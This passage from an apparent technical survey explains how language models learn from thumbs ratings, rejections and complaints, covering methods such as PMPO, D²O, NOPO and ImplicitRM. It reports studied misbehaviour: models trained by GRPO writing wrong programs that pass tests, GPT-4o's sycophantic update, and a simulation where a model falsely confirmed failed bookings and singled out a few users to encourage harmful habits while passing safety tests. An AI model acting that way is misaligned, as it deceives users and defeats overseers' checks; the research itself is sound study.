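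With the term in place, the best policy depends on β. If annotators reject all 300 bad answers in the running example, Z is 0.3 and β should be 3.33. The best policy then never gives a bad answer and keeps the good ones in their original proportions. At β = 5, 12.5% of the best policy's answers would still be bad, and below 3.33 the objective again has no maximum. The correct value also differs between prompts, but Abdolmaleki and colleagues use a single hand-tuned β, so prompts with few failures get a lower β than the derivation recommends.

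If people flag only some of the failures, the learner is trained to match all the unflagged answers, including the remaining failures. With the usual 40% reaction rate, users flag 120 answers and leave 880, of which 700 are good. A learner that matches those 880 exactly gives good answers 80% of the time instead of 70%. Repeating the process with fresh answers raises this to 87% and then 92%. But if users never notice a kind of fault, more rounds won't remove it.

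### Accept-only, reject-only and combined training

Abdolmaleki and colleagues first tested PMPO on simple mathematical functions and simulated robots. In the robot tasks, the learner proposed four actions at each step. A separate network estimated how good they were, and the researchers labelled the best two as accepted and the worst two as rejected. Humanoid robots learned to stand, walk and run whether training used only the accepted actions, only the rejected ones, or both.

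Reject-only training needed a β above 1 and could collapse quickly without the reference-model term. Accept-only training worked at every β tested, including zero. Since half of the actions counted as rejected, the derivation recommends a β of 1/0.5 = 2, and the reject-only training used that value.

In a harder test, a robot arm learned to stack objects from 140,000 recorded attempts, many of them poor. Only the first 40,000 were labeled accept or reject, again by a network.

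| Training signal | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Imitating all the recordings | 24 |
| Accepted steps | 27 |
| Imitation and accepted steps | 26 |
| Imitation and rejected steps | 77 |
| Imitation, accepted and rejected steps | 93 |

A learner trained only to imitate copied the bad attempts along with the good ones, and training on the rejections as well undid much of that damage. Here imitation also served as the reference-model term. Abdolmaleki and colleagues built the data set to make the effect strong, and they say it may be smaller in more natural settings.

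They also trained Gemma 2B, a small language model from Google. It wrote four answers to each prompt, and a reward model built from human preferences split them into the best two and the worst two. All three versions learned. The combined version learned fastest, so it was also the quickest to exploit errors in the reward model. Partway through training, its answers began to do worse in GPT-4's comparisons with the original model's answers.

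### Training on answers that people rejected

In *Negating Negatives*, Duan, Yi and colleagues (2024) used rejections that came directly from people, taken from a safety data set in which annotators had compared pairs of answers. Annotators had to prefer one answer even when both were harmful, and the researchers found that a noticeable share of the preferred answers were toxic. They therefore kept only the rejected answer from each of about 14,000 pairs.

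Simply making these answers less likely helped little. The harmfulness score of the 7-billion-parameter Alpaca model fell only from 1.36 to 1.21, and GPT-4 rated the new model's answer above the original's in only 20% of comparisons.

Duan and colleagues' method, D²O, also gives the learner answers to move towards. For each rejected answer, the learner writes 11 answers of its own, and training makes these more likely relative to the rejected one. Harmfulness fell to −4.27, and GPT-4 preferred the new model in 62% of comparisons. A standard method that learned from pairs, with 23 times as many human labels, reached a harmfulness of −3.16 and was preferred in 40% of comparisons.

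But the learner had guidance besides the human rejections, since some of the instructions the researchers used to generate its own answers told it to behave morally. Without the added instructions, harmfulness fell only to 1.09, and the new model won 22% of comparisons and tied in most of the rest.

D²O also made Alpaca slightly less helpful, lowering its helpfulness score from −11.86 to −13.17. In another test, the researchers trained the small model Phi-3-mini with added good examples that GPT-4o had helped to select. Harmfulness hardly changed, from −15.13 to −15.35, but helpfulness rose from −2.16 to 0.78. This fits the idea that a model can learn from rejections what to avoid, but not what makes an acceptable answer better.

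### Successes alone compared with failures alone

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, studied learning from correct and wrong answers separately in mathematics training. Their models wrote eight answers to each of 7,500 problems, and a verifier compared the final results with the known solutions. One version of each model learned only from its correct answers, with a reward of +1, and another only from its wrong answers, with a reward of −1.

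The researchers measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. A high score on one attempt requires accuracy, while a high score on 256 attempts also requires variety. These are the results, in percent, for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics:

| Training | MATH, 1 attempt | MATH, 256 attempts | AIME 2025, 1 attempt | AIME 2025, 256 attempts |
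|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Successes only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Failures only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| GRPO (both) | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| Failures, plus successes at one-tenth weight | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

Training on failures improved the model's accuracy on single attempts about as much as GRPO did and kept its answers varied. Training on successes made its answers less varied, so with 256 attempts it solved fewer problems than before training. The MATH results are stronger evidence than the AIME 2025 results, because AIME 2025 has only 30 problems. On AIME 2025, the model trained only on failures and the model before training differed by two problems at 256 attempts.

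The verifier judged every answer, so the two kinds of training would have been identical if the averages had been exact. The difference must come from practical details, such as learning from only eight answers per problem and making several updates on each batch.

PMPO needs a penalty for moving away from the reference model when it learns only from rejections, but Zhu and colleagues didn't use one. They could do without it partly because the chance of failure can't fall below zero, which limits their objective. Their model also kept writing fresh answers, so once it stopped making a mistake, the penalties for that mistake stopped too. After hundreds of updates on failures alone, performance still declined noticeably, but it didn't when training also included successes at one-tenth weight.

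Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, repeated the comparison on three models and got less encouraging results:

| Model | Successes only | Failures only |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Improved, but less than with both | Improved, but less than with both |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Reasoning got worse | Reasoning got worse |
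| Qwen3-8B-Base | Reward fell sharply, then recovered as the model learned to guess answers without reasoning | Reward fluctuated without steady progress, and the model began to produce garbled text |

One would expect the garbled text if penalties keep moving probability away from likely words and nothing indicates where it should go. The guessing arose instead because the verifier checked only the final answer, so a lucky guess scored as well as a careful solution.

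Both studies found that training on successes reduces variety, that training on failures preserves it, and that using some of each works best. Both also found gains from failures alone on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, where Tang and colleagues got their best results with successes at half the weight of failures. Their findings differ mainly on whether failures alone are enough for other models. Tang and colleagues trained for 300 steps and made more updates on each batch, which may explain why they saw a decline that Zhu and colleagues saw only in longer runs.

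Neither study used human feedback. A verifier caught every wrong final answer, so when it reported no failure, the final answer was correct. The results are evidence about how the two kinds of update behave, but they don't show how well a model would learn from users who report only some of its failures.

### Checks that can reject an answer but not confirm it

Incomplete automatic checks are closer to human complaints. In *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, Xu, He and colleagues (2026) studied checks whose rejections are reliable but whose passes are not. For programming problems, they used only the tests that come with the problem statement, which in the CodeContests benchmark meant about two per problem, compared with 12 in the full set. For logic puzzles, a program checked that the answer had the right format and used permitted values, but ignored the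 clues. For mathematics, the model checked its own solutions for errors.

The researchers compared each check with the true answers, which they kept out of training. These are the figures for Qwen3-4B before training, with the running example's thumbs-down button added for comparison:

| Check | Rejected answers that are wrong | Passed answers that are wrong | Wrong answers that the check rejects |
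|---|---|---|---|
| Program tests, CodeContests | 100% | 21% | 91% |
| Program tests, LiveCodeBench | 100% | 24% | 89% |
| Program tests, TACO | 100% | 65% | 88% |
| Format and value check, ZebraLogic | 100% | 73% | 35% |
| Model checking itself, OlympiadBench | 96% | 46% | 13% |
| Thumbs-down button, running example | 100% | 20% | 40% |

The share of wrong answers a check catches doesn't determine what share of the answers it passes are wrong. The tests for TACO catch 88% of wrong programs, but most programs that pass are still wrong because the model solves so few of these problems. The mathematics check misses most errors, partly because it was instructed to accept a solution when in doubt.

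GRPO rewards every answer that passes, including wrong ones. Xu and colleagues' method, NOPO, gives passing answers no reward and penalises only rejected ones. The loss for a rejected answer is

(2/β) · log(1 + (π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))^β)

Here β controls how fast the push against an answer fades as the answer becomes rarer. The push has strength 1 when the learner gives the answer as often as the reference model does. At the researchers' setting of β = 0.1, it falls to half strength only once the learner is about 59,000 times less likely than the reference model to give the answer. In an answer thousands of words long, a drop that large requires only a tiny change in the probability of each word.

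NOPO then multiplies each penalty by the share of answers to the same question that passed the check. The model writes 16 answers to each question. If 8 pass, the other 8 each get a weight of one half, for a total of 4. If 4 pass, the other 12 each get a weight of one quarter, for a total of 3. If none pass, every weight is zero, so the question has no effect on training.

This last rule exists because when every answer fails, there is no evidence that the model can produce a better one, so penalties might only replace one failure with another. NOPO uses the number of passing answers as evidence that the model can produce better answers than the failed ones, without assuming that any particular passing answer is correct. The disadvantage is that the model learns nothing from the questions that are hardest for it.

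Xu and colleagues judged the trained models with full tests or known answers. The results for Qwen3-4B, again in percent, were:

| Training | Five benchmarks, 16 attempts | CodeContests, 1 attempt | CodeContests, 512 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9 | 25.0 | 51.1 |
| GRPO | 48.9 | 37.2 | 48.5 |
| Failures, plus successes at one-tenth weight | 50.7 | 22.4 | 63.6 |
| NOPO | 52.9 | 26.9 | 67.0 |

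With 16 attempts, NOPO had the best score in nine of ten combinations of benchmark and model. With a single attempt, GRPO was far better on CodeContests, and NOPO did slightly worse than the untrained model on LiveCodeBench. NOPO is therefore useful when something else, such as a full set of tests, can pick the correct answer out of many, but GRPO would be better for a chatbot user who sees only one answer.

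The main results come from the problems the models trained on, although training did not use the full tests or true answers. On new problems from three other programming benchmarks, NOPO averaged 29.5% after training on CodeContests, compared with 23.3% for GRPO and 23.7% for the untrained model.

GRPO also appears to have taught the model to write wrong programs that pass the tests. After GRPO training on CodeContests, a larger share of the programs that passed the public tests were wrong. With NOPO, this share fell from 21% to 17%.

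NOPO depends on catching a reasonable share of failures. On OlympiadBench, where the check caught only 9–13% of wrong answers, NOPO beat GRPO by 0.9 points with one model and lost by 0.5 points with the other. Training that relied mostly on penalties could also become unstable, with the models' outputs growing increasingly random. Xu and colleagues watched for this and used the last version saved before it happened. Like GRPO, NOPO needs a group of answers to each question, so it is no better suited to learning from user complaints.

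### Reviewers miss more faults when faults are rare

How well people catch faults depends partly on how often they encounter them. In a 2005 search task by Wolfe and colleagues, participants missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

Other researchers have since found the same effect in many settings. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* lists trained radiologists, airport security officers and drivers watching for hazards among the people affected. Targets are even rarer in breast screening than in Wolfe's experiment. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* puts the rate of breast cancer in Australia at about 0.1%.

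People may miss rare targets because they get used to answering "nothing there", stop searching too soon or fail to recognise a target when they look at it. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested whether mind wandering also explains these misses. Sixty people each searched 1,420 displays for a letter T among Ls. The T appeared in 10% of displays for one group and in 50% for the other. After a quarter of the displays, the researchers asked whether the person had been thinking about the task. People were more likely to miss the T when it was rare, and in most of their analyses the researchers attributed most of this effect to mind wandering. The finding relies on people reporting their lapses honestly.

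The effect is hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including slower responses and searching in pairs. The only one that increased detection was inserting short periods with many targets and telling people how they had done, but this also produced more false alarms. Paying people more for finding rare targets also helps, according to *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, but how often a target appears has a stronger influence than the reward.

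In all these experiments, people look for something in a picture or a scene. Reviewing a chatbot's answers requires reading and thinking, so the size of the effect may differ. But reviewers also see long runs of acceptable answers with an occasional fault, so they probably don't stay equally alert throughout.

If the figures from 2005 did apply to a reviewer who looks at 10,000 answers and never flags a good one, the results would be:

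| | Half the answers are bad | 1% of the answers are bad |
|---|---|---|
| Bad answers that she flags | 4,650 | 70 |
| Bad answers that she misses | 350 | 30 |
| L, the strength of silence as evidence | 14.3 | 3.3 |
| Chance that an unflagged answer is good | 93.5% | 99.7% |

An unflagged answer is more likely to be good in the second case, but only because nearly all the answers are good. The reviewer's silence is much weaker evidence than before. A team that still assumed the 7% miss rate it measured early on would expect seven missed faults, when there are 30. A method that treats silence as approval, such as EIL, would train the learner to repeat the missed faults. Counting flags would also overstate the improvement, because the number of flags falls by a factor of 66 while the number of bad answers falls by a factor of 50.

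Flags also become less reliable when bad answers are rare, just as approvals do when real improvements are rare. Suppose a reviewer checks 10,000 answers and wrongly flags 1% of the good ones. If half the answers are bad, there are 50 false flags and 4,650 correct ones. If 1% are bad, there are 99 false flags and 70 correct ones, so most of the answers that training suppresses are good. A method like NOPO, which treats every rejection as correct, would then need a second check on the flagged answers to be safe.

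A team can measure the current miss rate by mixing known bad answers into the reviewer's work and counting how many she flags. The resulting value for L is probably too optimistic. If the team adds enough bad answers to get a precise estimate, faults are no longer rare and the reviewer becomes more alert. The added faults may also be easier to spot than those that remain after training has removed the faults people usually notice.

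## Feedback from the users who choose to react

Planted faults can test paid reviewers but not a product's users, who see only their own conversations and choose when to react. That choice creates selection bias, because the answers users judge differ systematically from the ones they don't. Disappointed users may react more readily than satisfied ones, and some kinds of answer attract reactions whatever their quality, as when Meta's users gave hearts to goodbyes. A few people press the buttons often while most never do, so the flags may reflect the taste of a small group.

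### One log, many possible levels of quality

The running example's 70 thumbs-up and 120 thumbs-down per 1,000 answers fit a chatbot with 30% good answers as well as one with 70%, and the full range of possibilities is much wider. Let q be the share of good answers, a the reaction rate for good answers and b the reaction rate for bad ones. If every flag is correct, then

q · a = 0.07 and (1 − q) · b = 0.12

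Two equations cannot determine three unknowns. For almost any value of q, some pair of reaction rates reproduces the log exactly:

| Share of good answers | Reaction rate for good answers | Reaction rate for bad answers | Ratio b/a |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 70% | 13% | 0.2 |
| 30% | 23% | 17% | 0.7 |
| 37% | 19% | 19% | 1 |
| 70% | 10% | 40% | 4 |
| 85% | 8% | 80% | 9.7 |

A team that reads the 37% on its dashboard as a success rate is assuming that satisfied and dissatisfied users react equally often, as in the third row. At least 70 answers are good and at least 120 are bad, so the true share of good answers is between 7% and 88%. A bigger log doesn't narrow this range, because 700,000 thumbs-up and 1.2 million thumbs-down for 10 million answers would fit the same five rows.

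One more number would settle the matter. If κ is the ratio b/a, U the number of thumbs-up and D the number of thumbs-down, then

q = κU / (κU + D)

With κ = 4 this gives 280/400, or 70%. But nothing in the two counts reveals κ.

Comparing two versions of a chatbot has the same weakness. Suppose an update lowers the share of good answers from 70% to 65% but also makes the tone friendlier, so that users praise 15% of good answers instead of 10% and complain about 30% of bad ones instead of 40%. The share of flags that are positive then rises from 37% to 48%, and the update looks like a clear success.

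### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Before releasing the GPT-4o update that it soon withdrew, OpenAI ran A/B tests, which give different versions of a product to different users at the same time. In these tests, OpenAI gives a small number of users the new model and looks at thumbs ratings, preferences between answers shown side by side, and patterns of use.

The A/B tests suggested that users liked the new model, and OpenAI's tests on fixed sets of prompts generally looked good too. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they didn't explicitly identify sycophancy, and some were more worried about changes in tone and style. None of the tests OpenAI required before a launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI relied on the favourable test results over the testers' impressions, which it later called the wrong decision.

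*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, in the Khaleej Times, gives employees' accounts of the same choice. Four said users preferred the new version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to keep the conversation going and to validate the user.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

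OpenAI presented the thumbs data as one of several possible contributors to the shift. The update also changed how the model used memory and added fresher data, among other things. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that each "may have played a part" once combined. It wrote that user feedback can sometimes favour more agreeable responses, "likely amplifying the shift we saw". The size of this effect is unknown, because OpenAI reported no experiment that removed the thumbs reward and kept the other changes. OpenAI also defended the signal as often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong.

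OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, describes thumbs ratings as a regular part of teaching the model how to behave. It attributes the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback and commits OpenAI to giving heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. OpenAI's *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) reports that the company had "changed how we use feedback" but does not explain how, so it is unclear whether thumbs ratings still served as a reward.

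The August post also says OpenAI pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly. If the employees' account is right, the sycophantic model also did better on daily return. Measuring satisfaction over a longer period may not remove the bias, because people can keep coming back to a chatbot that flatters them.

### A model that treats a few users differently

In a simulation, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) found that a handful of unusual users can have considerable influence on a model trained on everybody's reactions. Their paper, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, describes training Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, with a method that needs only single answers labelled good or bad. Other language models played the users and gave the thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings.

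The simulated users discussed personal problems, booked tickets, asked for advice about a risky choice or asked about politics. When all of them rewarded harmful answers, the model learned to give such answers within a few rounds of training. In the booking setting, the tool failed, and users, who couldn't see its output, reacted badly to hearing about errors. The model learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded.

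The researchers then changed the conversations about personal problems so that only 2% of users rewarded the model for encouraging their harmful habits. The model learned to recognise those users from details about them in the prompt. It encouraged their habits and gave everyone else appropriate advice.

The other 98% offered no protection because, at the ideal end point of training, the reward reweights the reference model's answers separately for each prompt. If the prompt reveals what kind of user is asking, other users' rewards don't affect the result for that prompt. The size of the group affects how quickly the model finds the behaviour, but not whether it scores best. Paid annotators are harder to exploit this way because, as Williams and colleagues point out, the model usually has no information about which annotator will judge it.

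The attempted remedies worked only partly. Mixing in safety data, even as 75% of the training examples, improved the model's scores on safety tests but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. Using another language model to discard harmful conversations helped more in some settings. In the booking setting, this filtering stopped the false confirmations, but the trained model learned to talk users out of booking. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity mostly missed the problem, and they showed no difference between the original model and the one trained with the 2% group.

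The experiment involved no real people, and the researchers decided which users would reward harmful answers. It therefore shows how such reactions affect training, but not how common they are. However, a small minority of users reacting this way is enough to produce the result, and the harmful behaviour also appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

### What users write in their next message

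Users who ignore the buttons may still complain in their next message. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) labels the later user messages in 109 conversations from two public collections. In WildChat, which records people using a free chatbot for everyday tasks, 30 of the 34 second messages contained feedback on the first answer. In LMSYS, where many users came to compare models, 43 of 74 did. Most of the feedback was negative. People rephrased the request, pointed out a mistake or asked for something that was missing.

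This is far more feedback than buttons usually collect, but it is still voluntary, and a user who gives up and closes the window leaves none. Software must also find the feedback among the other messages. GPT-4o-mini, which the researchers used to search larger samples, found only 36% of the messages that people had labelled as feedback, and 39% of the messages it picked out were not feedback.

Praise was rare, and in both collections the prompts that led to it were slightly more toxic than random ones, because users tended to praise the model for going along with an improper request. In LMSYS, many of these conversations were jailbreaks, which are attempts to get round a model's safety training. But in WildChat, praised answers tended to follow the best-written prompts. Praise can therefore be a good training signal in one product and a harmful one in another.

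Liu and colleagues then trained small models on this feedback. In most versions, GPT-4o-mini wrote better answers to users' prompts and the small model imitated them. These are the results for Vicuna-7B with the WildChat conversations:

| Training | MT-Bench (short questions) | WildBench (longer, harder requests) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 26.0 |
| Towards praised answers and away from criticised ones | 6.15 | 24.3 |
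| New answers to random prompts | 6.19 | 28.7 |
| New answers to prompts that led to complaints | 6.38 | 28.0 |
| New answers that also used the complaint | 6.86 | 23.4 |

Using the content of the complaints gave the best result on one benchmark and the worst on the other, WildBench. The researchers suggest, as one explanation, that WildBench requests are already clear, so a model that has learned to guess what users want but haven't said may follow those requests less closely.

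Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, blame the evaluation instead. They asked two models to revise answers from real conversations, with and without the user's complaint. Gemini 3 Flash resolved the complaint in 89% of cases with it and 70% without it, and the much smaller Qwen3-8B did so in 53% and 26%. A stronger model then compared the two revisions without access to the complaint. When only the revision written with the complaint had resolved it, this judge preferred that revision 34% of the time for Gemini and 54% for Qwen. MT-Bench and WildBench scores also come from a language model, so they may undervalue what models learn from complaints.

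The figures for real conversations rely on a language model's judgment of whether each revision had resolved the complaint, and human annotators agreed with that judgment only slightly more than chance would predict (a Cohen's kappa of 0.24, where 1 is perfect agreement). Agreement was much better, at 0.81, in a second experiment where the researchers had planted a known error in each answer. In that experiment, a complaint raised the share of errors fixed from 86% to 96% for Gemini and from 43% to 78% for Qwen. This is good evidence that complaints help a model repair a particular answer, but it doesn't settle whether training on them improves answers to other questions.

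Many complaints also apply only to the person who made them. If someone asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should have been vegan, that doesn't make the first recipe a bad answer for other users. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a language model to filter the complaints, and it classified only 48% of them as relevant to all users who asked the same question.

### Learning from praise and silence

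Correcting selection bias requires estimating what the users who didn't react thought. When the only button is a thumbs-up, the log contains some answers known to be good and far more of unknown quality. Positive-unlabelled learning methods are designed for such data. They treat the unmarked answers as a mixture of good and bad, instead of counting them all as bad, as the simplest approach would.

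Researchers usually assume that every good answer has the same probability c of being praised. An answer that has probability q(x) of being good then has probability c · q(x) of being praised. A reward model trained to predict praise will rank answers correctly, and dividing its prediction by c gives the probability that an answer is good. In the running example, c is 0.1 and users praise 7% of all answers, so 70% of all answers are good.

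Some methods make the correction in the training loss. They first count all 1,000 answers as bad. Each of the 70 praised answers stands for ten good ones, so for each, the method adds ten examples like it labeled good and subtracts ten labeled bad. This gives the correct totals of 700 good and 300 bad.

The team still needs another source for either c or the overall share of good answers. The assumption also fails in the earlier two-style example, where users praised 5% of the good answers in the brief, accurate style A and 20% of those in the chatty style B. Dividing both styles' scores by the same c leaves B with the higher score.

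If the team knew the rate for each style, it could count each thumbs-up for A as 20 good answers and each thumbs-up for B as 5. With 1,000 answers in each style, A's 45 thumbs-up would then count as 900 good answers and B's 120 as 600, which are the correct totals. This method, called inverse propensity weighting, works well once the rates are known, so the main difficulty is finding them.

### Estimating preference and action together

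Wang and colleagues try to learn the rates from the log itself. Their method, ImplicitRM, builds on their distinction between liking an answer and acting on it, which divides the answers into four groups. The numbers below are for the thumbs-up-only chatbot, supposing that 10% of users are inclined to press the button when they like an answer:

| Group | Answers | What the log shows |
|---|---|---|
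| Good answer, active user | 70 | Thumbs-up |
| Good answer, passive user | 630 | Nothing |
| Bad answer, active user | 30 | Nothing |
| Bad answer, passive user | 270 | Nothing |

ImplicitRM trains two small networks on top of a language model. One estimates the probability p that the user likes an answer, and the other estimates the probability t that the user acts. For an unmarked answer, the probability that it belongs to the second group is

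p(1 − t) / (1 − pt)

and the other two groups have similar formulas. With p = 0.7 and t = 0.1, an unmarked answer has a 68% chance of being good with a passive user, a 3% chance of being bad with an active user and a 29% chance of being bad with a passive user. The preference network therefore trains on this answer as 68% good and 32% bad, and the action network trains on it as 3% active and 97% passive. A marked answer counts as fully good and fully active. The method then recalculates the group probabilities with the updated networks and repeats the process.

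Wang and colleagues prove that the loss is unbiased, meaning that on average it equals the loss the team would compute if it knew every user's true preference. The proof requires the estimated group probabilities to match the true ones, which is demanding because the true ones are unknown and the method has to estimate them.

The log alone can't guarantee that they match, because it shows only how often each kind of answer gets a mark, which is the product of p and t. The formulas also treat p and t symmetrically, so swapping the two networks' estimates would fit the log equally well. If 4.5% of style A's answers get praise, A may be a good style that people seldom praise or a terrible one that they praise whenever it succeeds. Which of these the networks settle on depends on something other than the log, such as their starting values or the kinds of pattern they learn most easily.

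In tests, ImplicitRM did better than 15 other methods on the main measure, R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than the average:

| Data set | Silence counted as bad | Best other method | ImplicitRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.15 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.79 |

Older methods already achieved most of the improvement over the simplest approach. Wang and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B with the resulting reward models. It scored 0.84 on HarmBench, a safety test, when the reward model had counted silence as bad, 0.91 with the best other method and 0.93 with ImplicitRM.

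These data sets contain a rating for every answer, and the researchers simulated missing feedback by hiding some of the ratings. The simulated chance that a user would react depended only on whether the answer was good, and the researchers adjusted the number of marks by hiding ratings of good answers at random. Every good answer therefore had the same chance of a mark, as positive-unlabelled learning usually assumes. The results show that ImplicitRM copes well with unmarked good answers, but they don't test the harder case that motivated it, where some kinds of good answer are more likely to be marked than others. The method also treats every mark as approval, so it would learn from a misclick as if the user had meant it.

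### Adding outside knowledge about reaction rates

Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, have the more modest aim of estimating the overall share of good answers. They first sort conversations into topics, because part of the bias arises from some topics attracting more reactions than others.

The running example shows how much this helps. Its 500 easy questions got 450 good answers and its 500 hard ones got 250. With the usual reaction rates, the flags are:

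| Questions | Thumbs-up | Thumbs-down | Positive share of flags | True share of good answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 45 | 20 | 69% | 90% |
| Hard | 25 | 100 | 20% | 50% |
| All | 70 | 120 | 37% | 70% |

Hard questions account for two thirds of the flags but only half of the answers. Weighting each topic by its share of answers raises the estimated satisfaction rate from 37% to 45%, still far below the true rate of 70%. The estimate remains too low because, within each topic, dissatisfied users are four times as likely to react as satisfied ones.

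If both topics have the same two reaction rates, the four counts are enough to work out everything, and the calculation gives exactly 90% and 50%. But the result is sensitive to that assumption. If users complained about 80% of the bad answers to easy questions and nothing else changed, the same calculation would give an overall share of 60%.

Morandi and Viswanathan tested several such corrections on UltraFeedback, using GPT-4's ratings as the truth. Their software found 18 topics and discarded almost half of the answers because they fitted none of them. The simulated users reacted to between 2% and 12% of good answers, depending on the topic, and reacted more often to bad ones. The true share of good answers was 62.5%. The table gives each estimate's error in percentage points:

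| Bad answers draw at most | Plain average of flags | Average weighted by topic | Model with outside knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same number of reactions | 2.5 | 0.2 | 12.5 |
| 3 times as many | 18.0 | 11.8 | 4.4 |
| 10 times as many | 36.3 | 24.6 | 7.7 |
| 30 times as many | 43.0 | 31.2 | 12.9 |

The paper's abstract gives the error of the plain average as 25 to 43 points, but the results include errors as low as 2.5 points. When satisfied and dissatisfied users react equally often, the plain average is nearly right and the elaborate model makes the estimate worse.

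The outside knowledge consists of loose assumptions that users react to roughly 7% of good answers and are about 2.5 times as likely to react to a bad one. In the test with ratios of up to 10, a model without these assumptions but with separate reaction rates for each topic estimated that 30% of the answers were good. A model that assumed the same rates for every topic estimated 85%.

How well a model predicts the flags is a poor guide to whether it is right. One model that ignored the difference between satisfied and dissatisfied users predicted the flags almost as well as the best model, but underestimated quality by 26 points.

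The two assumptions suited this test well because the simulated reaction rates for good answers averaged 7%. The experiment therefore shows what a team can do with roughly correct outside knowledge. Even then, the 95% interval in the test with ratios of up to 10 ran from 38% to 72%. Such intervals contained the true value in all 50 repetitions, but this one is too wide to distinguish a poor system from a fairly good one.

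For a real product, Morandi and Viswanathan suggest estimating the two numbers from the dashboard by assuming that about half of the answers are good. The reaction rate for good answers is then twice the thumbs-up rate, and κ is the number of thumbs-down divided by the number of thumbs-up. In the running example this gives 14% and 1.7. Putting those numbers back into the equations gives a share of good answers of exactly 50% for any log, because the calculation assumed 50%. Morandi and Viswanathan reply that their assumptions are loose enough to allow for the error. Loose assumptions widen the interval, but they don't help determine whether the true share is above or below 50%.

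### Judging a random sample

A team can get the missing information by having people judge every answer in a random sample of the chatbot's output, including answers that drew no reaction. Users' habits then don't affect which answers get judged.

The sample doesn't need to be large. If 70% of answers are good and people judge n of them, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 · √(0.7 × 0.3 / n)

For 200 answers, the margin of error is 6.4 percentage points, which is small enough to rule out that only 30% are good. In Morandi and Viswanathan's test, their model used about 1,700 flags and gave an interval 34 points wide. Judging 100 randomly chosen answers would have given an interval 19 points wide.

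The sample also makes the existing flags more useful. Once the team knows that about 70% of answers are good, it can work out from the log that users react to about 10% of good answers (9% to 11%, allowing for the margin of error) and about 40% of bad ones (33% to 51%). It can then use the formula with κ to track quality from day to day, until a redesigned button or a new model changes how often users react and the team needs a new sample.

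Random judgements can correct the training signal too. If people judge 100 answers in each of the chatbot's two styles, they will find about 90 good answers in style A and 60 in style B. The 30-point difference is well above its 11-point margin of error. These 200 judgements would show that training on praise favours the worse style, which no number of thumbs-up could show. Developers could also use them to check which of the two estimates from a method like ImplicitRM is the preference. Morandi and Viswanathan likewise recommend checking their model against a small set of answers that people have judged.

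If the flags are reliable, the team can save effort by sampling only from the unflagged answers. In the running example, using 200 judgements this way reduces the margin of error from 6.4 points to 4.7, because nobody has to judge the 190 flagged answers again.

After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI scored responses for sycophancy and used the score as a reward when training GPT-5. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that in a random sample of responses from early A/B tests, sycophancy was 69% less common than with the latest GPT-4o among free users and 75% less common among paying users. Unlike thumbs ratings, such a sample includes people who were happy with the flattery and people who never press buttons. OpenAI called these figures preliminary, and they don't show how common sycophancy still was. Judgements from people who had no part in designing the reward would be stronger evidence,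 since a model can learn to satisfy a particular scoring method.

Random samples are much less useful for rare faults. If people judge 200 answers and don't find a particular fault, as many as 1.5% of all answers could still contain it. To have a 95% chance of seeing a fault that occurs once in 1,000 answers, they would need to judge about 3,000. A sample of 200 would include only about four answers to the 2% of users whom Williams's model treated differently. A team can, for example, sample the conversations it considers risky ten times as often and count each as a tenth to correct for this.

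The judges also need to know more than the user did. If they see only the conversation, without the booking tool's error message, they can't tell a false booking confirmation from a true one and would approve both.

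## Yes-or-no labels compared with pairwise preferences

People who judge a random sample can be asked whether an output is good enough or which of two outputs is better. A yes-or-no label shows whether an output meets the rater's own standard. It doesn't distinguish a barely acceptable output from an excellent one, or a near miss from gibberish. A pairwise preference ranks two outputs, but it looks the same whether both are excellent or both are dangerous.

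### Why comparisons have no zero point

Reward models that learn from comparisons usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each answer a score r and assumes that the chance of a person preferring answer y₁ to answer y₂ is

σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

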